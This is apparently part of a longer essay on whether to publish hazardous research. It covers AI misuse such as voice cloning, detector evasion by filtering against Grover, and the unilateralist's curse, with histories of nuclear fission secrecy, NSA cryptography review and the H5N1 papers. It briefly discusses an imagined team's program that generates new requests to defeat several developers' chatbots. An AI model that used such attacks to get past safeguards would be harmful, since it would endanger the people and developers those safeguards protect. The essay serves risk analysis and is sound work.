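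Many misuses of AI exploit the way people normally deal with each other. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate the voice of a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. Employees' trust in a familiar voice can't be removed with an update, as a flaw in software can.

Detecting machine-made speech or text might help, but attackers can test their output against a detector and use only what gets through. In tests of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, articles that had passed its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many new ones. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. To protect companies from calls that fake a chief executive's voice, someone would have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing and deal with false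 alarms.

The balance is less clear for a method that raises a model's general capability. For example, a training technique might make a model much better at finding flaws in software. Few attackers could have invented the technique, but more could follow the published method, and more still could use the finished model's weights. Defenders could run the same model on their own code and patch the flaws it found, but it might find thousands at once. A few weeks' head start is often enough to fix one flaw but may be far too short for thousands, and many older devices, such as home routers, rarely get updates. If a technique instead improves a model's reasoning in every subject, a reviewer can't list the attacks that defenders should prepare for.

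The imagined chatbot attack is closer to the software case, since five developers can change their systems centrally. But the team's program writes new requests, so blocking the old ones may not help for long. Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model with the same weakness would also have to install a fix themselves, and someone using the copy for fraud would not want to.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued from examples and did not measure how often this happens. They also noted that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which gain less from publication because they can make discoveries themselves. This point is weaker when the defender is a school or a small bank.

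### The case for publishing anyway

Withholding a result is safe only while attackers don't already know it, and researchers can seldom tell whether they do. If the attackers in the lock example could already have done 90 of the 100 units of harm, publishing would have been better than staying silent, even though it prevented only 20% of the harm. Attackers have good reasons to keep a discovery to themselves, so the lack of known attacks is poor evidence that nobody can carry one out. Defenders who haven't heard of a method may also not recognise its effects when an attacker uses it.

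Secrecy can also lead defenders to rely on systems with weaknesses they don't know about, as it did with the ciphers that differential cryptanalysis could break. This didn't happen with SIKE because Castryck and Decru published their attack before governments and companies came to depend on the algorithm.

Shevlane and Dafoe treat the slowness of social defences as a reason for caution, but it is also an argument for early publication. If banks need five years to stop identifying customers by voice, they need to hear about voice imitation five years before criminals can do it cheaply. Early versions of a technology are often too poor or too expensive for most criminals, so a demonstration at that stage gives defenders time to prepare at fairly little risk. Waiting until the danger is obvious loses that time and protects nobody in the meantime.

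Early warning does less good when defenders already know about the danger or can't do anything about it. Telling the public to expect more fake text burdens every reader, and some may start to distrust true reports too. A warning also needn't include the method or, in the imagined team's case, any working requests.

A bare warning, though, is easy to ignore. Software companies often ignored flaws that researchers reported privately, and in the 1990s many researchers began publishing them, partly to force the companies to act. A public deadline still gives a company a reason to hurry. Private warnings also reach only the defenders the team can identify. It knows the five developers it tested, but not which hospitals or shops have built services on similar models.

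Readers who get no details can't check whether the danger is real, and a company that claims a result is dangerous may be protecting its business. Regulators who accept such a claim untested might write rules for a danger that doesn't exist. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that open publication shows outsiders some of what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories accountable.

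These arguments are strong for publishing that a problem exists, how severe it is, and enough evidence for others to take it seriously. They are weaker for publishing finished attack tools, which add little to the warning and move the Goldilocks zone towards the least skilled attackers. Defenders sometimes need the tool itself, because a security team may have to attack its own system to test a repair. Authors can meet that need through managed access, giving the code only to applicants they have vetted.

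### When one willing publisher is enough

Even a careful team can misjudge whether to withhold a result, and in an open field many teams may face the same decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this makes a bad outcome more likely even if everyone means well, because a group tends to take a step too often when any one member can take it alone. They call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

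Suppose N teams have found the same result, and publishing it would have a true value V for the world. V is negative, so nobody should publish. Each team estimates V with a random error e and publishes if its estimate, V + e, is above zero. That happens when e is greater than −V. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x, each team wrongly publishes with probability p = 1 − F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N teams hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is

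1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that at least one team publishes approaches certainty as the number of teams rises, unless the result is so harmful that no team could misjudge it. The model doesn't assume that researchers are selfish or reckless. Even if each team is as likely to overestimate V as to underestimate it, the most optimistic team decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

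If ten teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful result to be safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If six of the ten must agree before anyone publishes, the chance falls to about 0.015%, because at least six have to make the same mistake.

Giving everyone a veto reverses the problem. Suppose a paper would do good, and each of ten reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any one of them can block it, they will do so 65% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors give the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. A company that requires several managers to approve each paper creates a similar problem, even if every manager is sensible.

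| Who decides, with ten people who each err 10% of the time | They publish a harmful paper | They block a beneficial paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of them can publish | 65% | almost never |
| One of them decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| Six must agree to publish | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Any one of them can veto | almost never | 65% |

If the paper is harmful, even the option in the second row is better than free publication. Bostrom and colleagues note that letting the tallest person decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. They prefer a majority vote, which is less vulnerable to one person's poor judgment.

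**Shared mistakes.** The 0.015% figure depends on the ten teams judging independently, and researchers in one field rarely do. They read the same papers, learn the same attitude to openness and may all lack the same knowledge about how criminals work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something about the result misleads every team, and that otherwise each team errs independently, at a rate that keeps its overall chance of error at 10%. The chance that at least one team publishes then falls from 65% to 45%, but the chance that six agree to publish rises from 0.015% to 5%.

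Shared errors therefore weaken the remedy much more than they weaken the curse. As with the assigned readers who shared blind spots, adding similar people helps little, so a panel would probably gain more from someone who investigates fraud than from an eleventh machine learning researcher.

The teams may also share a bias, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) distinguish from the curse itself in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. If everyone is too optimistic, even a single team is likely to publish something harmful. The curse may partly correct for shared excessive caution, at least while the number of teams is small. In AI, too much optimism seems more likely than too much caution, because researchers gain from publishing.

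**Rediscovery.** If the imagined team is one of the ten and decides to withhold, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish (1 − 0.9^9), so withholding keeps the result out of print only 39% of the time. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument, and they are right to do so when setting a rule for the whole field. But a team working without such a rule still faces the 61% chance that another team will publish.

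Rediscovery usually takes time, though, and the delay can be valuable. If one new team finds the result each month and has a 10% chance of publishing it, the secret lasts ten months on average. That is plenty of time to repair five chatbots, but it helps little if the weakness has no remedy. Each rediscovery also makes it more likely that an attacker has found the method, so the case for withholding the result weakens over time.

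A team can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone. If it is about to publish a result that others have withheld, it is probably the most optimistic of them, so it should require a larger expected benefit. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much larger, assuming that the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone team should publish if it estimates the value of publishing to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two teams and 1 with four. In practice a team seldom knows how many others there are, because those that withheld the result left no record of finding it.

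### Who should have a vote

People have to know what a sensitive result is before they can vote on whether to publish it. Ten teams that have already found the same attack can discuss it without spreading it further, but outsiders would have to be told about it, and telling everyone would amount to publishing it. The reviewers therefore have to be few enough to keep the secret and varied enough that they don't all make the same mistakes.

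Limiting the vote to people who could publish the result also distorts the outcome. Some researchers may have avoided the subject because they thought it dangerous, which would leave the more optimistic ones to vote. The people an attack would harm also have a claim to be heard. Bostrom made a related point in *Information Hazards*. He expected scholars to be biased towards promoting their own field and suggested that less prejudiced outsiders take part.

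An agreement among insiders can benefit them at everyone else's expense. The 2013 paper gives the example of a criminal cartel, which is less dangerous to others if its members find it hard to cooperate. Five AI companies that agreed to withhold dangerous findings could use the same agreement to withhold embarrassing ones. A majority vote among them would protect well against one company's poor judgment, but not against an interest they all share.

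Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes that concession as support for acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that society may once have been so hostile to dissent that the curse was a useful correction. That hostility has probably faded in science, which rewards people for being first.

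In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics of the curse but argued that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite possible side effects, because later trials are meant to catch harmful drugs. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three. The public has less protection from a dangerous paper than from a doubtful drug, because nothing like a clinical trial screens a preprint before people read it.

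### Szilard and Joliot in 1939

Early in 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would cause a chain reaction, which might power a city or destroy one. Nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. In New York in 1939, Szilard tried again with Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which by Szilard's account meant about 10%. Their colleague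 Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In the memoir published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter, which survives in their correspondence, was much less firm. In it Szilard warned of bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but said that the Americans had reached no definite conclusions and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy.

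No cable came for weeks. In March both groups independently found that fission releases neutrons, and Joliot's group published the finding in *Nature*. The Columbia University group had sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority, and the journal delayed publication.

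When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the most important number, how many neutrons each fission released, was still unpublished. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers.

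Joliot's group answered on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard cabled back that the Washington work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. The French decided to publish anyway. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to one published letter in the *Physical Review*, but Weart found several other reasons in later recollections by Joliot's colleagues.

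Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group feared being overtaken by competitors and losing funding for nuclear power research. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group supported. Like Fermi and Niels Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They imagined a bomb made from tons of natural uranium, since nobody had seriously considered separating enough of the rare form to make a practical weapon.

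On 22 April the French published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the error made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Within days, two German scientists wrote to their army about nuclear explosives, though it is hard to prove that the French paper prompted them. Publication also helped the French and American groups. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski recalled that they used each other's results in "a kind of collaboration by publication".

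The episode shows how easily one group can defeat a voluntary agreement, but it only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. In that model, everyone is judging the common good, whereas Joliot's group also cared about getting credit for discoveries first and about its funding. Several of the physicists made the same mistake about the bomb, so a vote among them might also have reached the wrong decision. Fermi accepted a majority decision at Columbia even though he thought Szilard's fears were exaggerated, but no one in Paris was part of that majority.

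It also does not show that secrecy would have worked. At least one other physicist, Joseph Rotblat in Poland, saw the same possibility in 1939 and at first told nobody. Chemists in Berlin had discovered uranium fission, and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves. Silence in Paris might have delayed Germany by some months, which could have mattered with a war about to start, but Germany never built a bomb.

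Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. American physicists came closer to such broad coverage in 1940, when a committee began to hold back papers on fission, but by then the French estimate had been in print for about a year.

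## How nuclear physics and cryptography reviewed papers before publication

In the summer of 1940, American physicists reached the kind of agreement that Szilard and Joliot had failed to reach in 1939, and they carried it out through the editors of scientific journals. Forty years later, the NSA began a similar arrangement for cryptography. In both cases, specialists checked papers for hazards before publication, and no law required authors to take part.

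### The Breit committee

For about a year after Joliot's refusal, American physicists decided individually what to withhold. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asked the journal not to print it yet. In a letter that survives with the Joliot and Szilard correspondence, the editor, John Tate, promised to hold the manuscript until Szilard released it. Szilard also wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, a figure that determined whether a reactor could use graphite. Fermi lost his temper, Weart writes, but kept the figure secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to.

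This method relied on somebody noticing the danger, and authors often didn't. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. But nobody stopped Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had not connected their work with fission. Their letter in the *Physical Review* of 15 June reported the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested against its publication.

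In April, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already asked a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to set up a committee to control what American journals published. The council created a general committee for research of military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, names five other members of the subcommittee, including Pegram, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Eugene Wigner. In the interview *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), Breit recalled that he and his colleagues trusted the reviewers although none had official clearance. He left out Szilard, who had argued for secrecy longer than anyone, because some people were prejudiced against him.

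A review began when an editor sent in a paper he was unsure about publishing. The National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* describes a broader rule, under which journals agreed to submit every paper on uranium or other defence research. Breit usually mailed copies to the whole subcommittee, then told the editor what it had decided. The subcommittee could clear a paper, or withhold it from print and circulate it to a limited number of researchers. Circulation preserved some of the checking for errors, since a few competent people could still test the result and build on it.

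Scientists whose papers were withheld kept their claim to have been first. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard thought withholding papers still hurt younger physicists, because they had not yet made a name for themselves. He had suggested to a government committee that these physicists receive extra pay, but the committee did almost nothing about secrecy.

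Within weeks Breit had almost completely stopped the publication of American fission research, and within a year the general committee had the cooperation of 237 journals. Editors soon had very little left to refer, because most physicists had joined war projects and were writing secret reports instead. The arrangement still formally existed in June 1945. Neither Smyth nor Weart gives a total for the papers reviewed. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that when Tate prepared to release the *Physical Review*'s withheld papers in March 1946, his list had 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics.

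The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable result the physicists withheld. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A published American figure might have led them to find the mistake, since open publication lets scientists check their results against other people's. But some historians think German officials knew purer graphite might work and judged it too expensive, so withholding the figure may have mattered less.

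Nobody had agreed how the secrecy would end. Tate wrote to Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, and gave him a chance to stop the release. Condon thought further delay would only hold up research, but the "spy scare hysteria" worried him. He suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had led the wartime bomb project's committee on declassification. Tolman replied in April that the papers belonged to their authors and that neither they nor Tate had a legal duty to consult anyone. He added that a prudent editor would still seek advice, since a few items might need to be removed.

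Many of the papers appeared in that month's issue, including two on the discovery of plutonium that their authors had submitted in January and March 1941. Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, so they still received credit despite the five-year delay.

### What Georgy Flerov noticed

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he went to a university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response and no new American papers on nuclear physics. Flerov concluded correctly that the Americans had a secret project, as Rudolf Peierls recounts in his review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart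 Soviet nuclear research.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much. Peierls writes that its effect is unclear, and Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained reports on the bomb. But his inference was sound, and it could be made without secret information. TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often for lack of new material.

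A complete halt in publication is more noticeable than one or two missing papers. Breit's reviewers could have made the halt less obvious by approving more harmless papers, but they would then have had to judge each one more carefully, and one mistake could have revealed the carbon figure. Germany already knew about fission, and the reviewers successfully withheld particular results that it lacked. But a government still deciding whether a bomb was worth pursuing could learn a great deal just by seeing that another country was taking the idea seriously.

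### Secret from its creation

The Breit committee relied on voluntary cooperation, as did the wartime Office of Censorship, which screened American periodicals and from 1943 looked for mentions of atomic energy. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today, the office had no legal power to enforce its requests. Congress made such restrictions enforceable by law for nuclear work in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

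The Act created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. People often call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone produces it, without an official having to review it. An early draft of the bill would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information, but the drafters found it difficult to separate the two.

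The rule also applies to people who have never worked for the government or seen a secret document. A physicist who works out restricted data at home from published sources cannot legally pass it to anyone without authorisation. *Security Classification of Information* notes that someone without a clearance might not even be allowed to keep it. Congress made declassification easier in 1954. Under Energy Department regulations from 1998, the secretary or deputy secretary must personally decide in writing that privately produced information falls under the rule. The secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

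The law makes review unnecessary in theory, but officials still have to learn about an article before they can object to it. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium when the commission asked them to.

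*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused a similar request in 1979. It planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had worked out how a hydrogen bomb works from interviews and unclassified sources. Morland wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the nuclear weapons debate. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained restricted data, and the government went to court.

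In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing essentially the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, ending the injunction after about six months, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

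The lawsuit probably revealed more than a quiet refusal to comment would have. Many readers might have ignored Morland, an amateur, but by suing, the government signalled to every weapons programme in the world that he was roughly right. His critics could still argue that even a partly accurate article would save another country time. Hansen's letter did not disprove that, and showed only that an order against one publisher could not control everyone who could work out the same idea.

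### How US courts treat an order not to publish

American courts call an order like Warren's a prior restraint, because it stops speech before publication instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has treated prior restraints as the most serious threat to it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court held that the government may use them only in exceptional cases. It suggested that the government might, for example, stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

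In 1971 the Nixon administration sought court orders to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying them. Several justices said the government might still be able to prosecute after publication. Prosecution may deter leakers, but it cannot make a published weapon design secret again.

Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article differed from the Pentagon Papers because the possible harm was much greater and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed the government to seek an injunction, whereas no comparable law had applied to the Papers. The government withdrew before any higher court could rule on his reasoning. *Security Classification of Information* describes the case as the only one the government has brought against a private party that refused to comply with the rules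 on restricted data. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether information can be secret from its creation when a private citizen works it out alone.

These limits apply to government orders. A journal may reject any paper, an author may agree to wait, and courts can hold a former intelligence officer to a contract he signed, as they did with Frank Snepp. A voluntary scheme therefore avoids the constitutional problem.

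### How the NSA came to ask for papers

Until the 1970s the NSA had almost no competition from academic cryptographers in the United States. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not read. It also had to protect American codes. Some of its equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, so a new theoretical result could shorten the useful life of machines already in service.

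In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to warn the institute that papers at its upcoming symposium might break the Arms Export Control Act. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the National Security Agency. Bobby Inman, then the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, with faculty members presenting some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

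The export rules covered technical information about encryption, and officials sometimes applied them to academic talks. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings among the causes of conflict with academics. But in 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring a license under these rules to publish privately developed cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won court rulings that license requirements for encryption source code were also an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

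The government had more power over inventors who applied for patents, because a 1951 law lets it order an applicant to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in 1978 for an encryption device he had designed without using government secrets. He could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders within months, after protests and press coverage.

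The NSA also reviewed research proposals. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the academic work, agreed in 1977 to send grant proposals on cryptography to the NSA, but said it would disregard objections that came without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher, because he thought publishing their likely results would damage national security. The NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to show the NSF any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for an answer. MIT, where Rivest worked, rejected the same wording. It said it already sent the NSA all its cryptography papers when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

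The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) treated invention secrecy, cryptography and restricted data as parts of one problem. In all three, the government claimed control over ideas it had not produced.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman argued publicly in 1979 that unrestrained discussion of cryptography could seriously harm American intelligence, and that some controls on work outside government were needed. He also asked academics to discuss the problem with him. The American Council on Education responded in 1980 by using NSF money to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

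The group first considered a law requiring authors to send every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected the idea partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.

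The NSA could either raise no objection to a paper or ask the author to change it, cut part of it or delay it. It would explain its reasons "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after losing an appeal, the author could publish the paper unchanged.

Davida, also a member, voted against the plan. He argued in a minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. Congress had faced much the same difficulty with atomic energy in 1946. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed. Inman gave him some reason to worry in January 1982 by urging scientists in other fields to accept similar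 reviews and warning that Congress might otherwise impose something stricter. However, Congress never made review of cryptography papers compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the system. It thought two affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcomes. He does not say whether or how the authors changed those papers. Cryptographers were then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the system reached a substantial part of the field. However, authors who expected an objection may have been the least likely to submit their papers.

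The NSA was only partly satisfied. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, might still be published, and that this would become more likely as private companies drew more people into the field. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, because copies would already be circulating when it objected.

In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, one of its cryptographers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, but reviewers elsewhere already had copies. One copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, and once he posted it on the internet, the NSA could no longer contain it.

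By then the voluntary system seems to have faded from use, perhaps because authors got little in return for submitting a paper and faced no penalty for ignoring the NSA. The NSA also had no power over the growing number of cryptographers in Europe, Israel and Japan, and companies wanted strong encryption to protect their own data. Wallerstein had noted in 1982 that too much secrecy about cryptography could damage national security by leaving banks and other businesses open to sabotage and fraud.

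### Conditions that made review work

The most obvious difference between the two schemes is that the physicists agreed on who the enemy was. German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army when Breit wrote to the editors. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Cryptographers faced no such emergency, and some regarded the NSA itself as the threat, since it might want to keep the public's codes weak enough for it to read. Secrecy about the design of the Data Encryption Standard had encouraged that suspicion.

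Physicists also submitted their papers to people they knew. Fermi, Urey and Wigner could see why a paper was dangerous, and they were withholding their own results too. The NSA had at least as much expertise in its field, but it could not always reveal its reasons for objecting to a paper, and it had an interest in reading other people's messages. A method that protected a bank's customers might also protect a foreign embassy. An honest NSA reviewer could correctly say that publishing the method would harm the agency's work, even if publication would do more good than harm overall.

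Journals mattered because an author had few other ways to reach a large audience. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, and the wider wartime system handled 237 journals, so the number of journals was less of an obstacle than it might seem. Cryptographers could bypass journals more easily. In 1977 *Scientific American* published a description of the RSA cipher with instructions for getting the technical report from MIT by post, and thousands of readers wrote in for a copy. By 1989 Gilmore could reach a large audience with only a network connection.

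Both fields were also small. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen cryptographers, most of whom worked with one another, and warned that other sciences had neither such close ties nor a single agency able to judge their papers. In September 2026, arXiv received as many submissions every two hours, on average, as the whole field of cryptography had published in a year.

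## How biology reviews dangerous research, including AI work on biology

In autumn 2011 two research groups were about to publish results on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had each produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals in this way. Health officials planning for a pandemic needed to know that it could, but the details might have helped someone start one.

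### Why the advisory board changed its mind

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts, which Fouchier had sent to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*. In December NIH (2011) announced that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented. The board's chair, the microbiologist Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that the worst-case scenarios were "just enormous".

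The recommendation was not binding, according to a National Academies timeline, although the health department agreed with it. It also came late, after the journals had received the manuscripts and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September.

At the end of March 2012, the board met for two days to consider revised versions of the papers and reversed its position. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision. Bostrom and colleagues prefer majority voting as a protection against the unilateralist's curse, though the journals could still have ignored the board's votes.

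NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the researchers had presented unpublished data and clarified their results. The mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that both caused severe disease and spread through the air between ferrets, so most members thought that nobody could use the papers to do harm in the near term. They had also seen new evidence that knowing about such mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in the wild. And they worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be holding back information those countries needed.

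The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that it could be misused soon. They thought the altered viruses spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They also expected few immediate benefits, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. Even after questioning the authors, a third of the voting members disagreed with the rest about what the data meant. Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, partly because the board also considered non-public evidence and arranged a classified briefing.

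In a letter that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. NIH disagreed, but it had funded both projects and provided the board's staff, so it was not an ideal organiser for a review of whether the work was too dangerous to publish.

### Nobody could deliver the missing details

National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that under the board's first plan, selected scientists would have received the full information. Laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks would have needed it to know which mutations to look for. The government began work on a secure system for sharing the details, but it was not ready when the board met again.

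NSABB attributed much of the difficulty to legal questions. Someone would have had to decide who qualified to receive the details, verify applicants in many countries and stop recipients from passing the details on. Export law probably made this harder, since results that researchers agree not to publish can lose the exemption for fundamental research. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript to *Science*, and granted it in April.

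In practice, removing the details in March would have kept them from the health laboratories that could use them. Both sides on the board called for a system of managed access, and some of the twelve members who voted to publish might have voted differently if one had been available. The health secretary accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

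### From manuscripts to proposals

The board had also concluded that checks for danger should begin before a manuscript is finished. The US government issued its first oversight policy for dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's meeting. The policy required agencies to check the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins. A second policy in 2014 assigned part of this review to universities. In 2017 the government added a pre-funding review for projects likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous.

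Reviewers who think a proposed experiment is too risky can ask for a safer one or refuse to fund it, so a dangerous virus and the knowledge of how to make it may never exist. They can also reduce the risk of a laboratory accident, which a review before publication comes too late to do. But they have to guess what the researchers will find.

Reviewers of a manuscript know the result, but the authors and their colleagues already know it too, so the reviewers can only limit who else learns the details. A harmless experiment can lead to a hazardous paper, for example if it unexpectedly reveals a weakness in a vaccine. Approval of a proposal is therefore poor evidence that anyone has considered whether the eventual paper is safe to publish.

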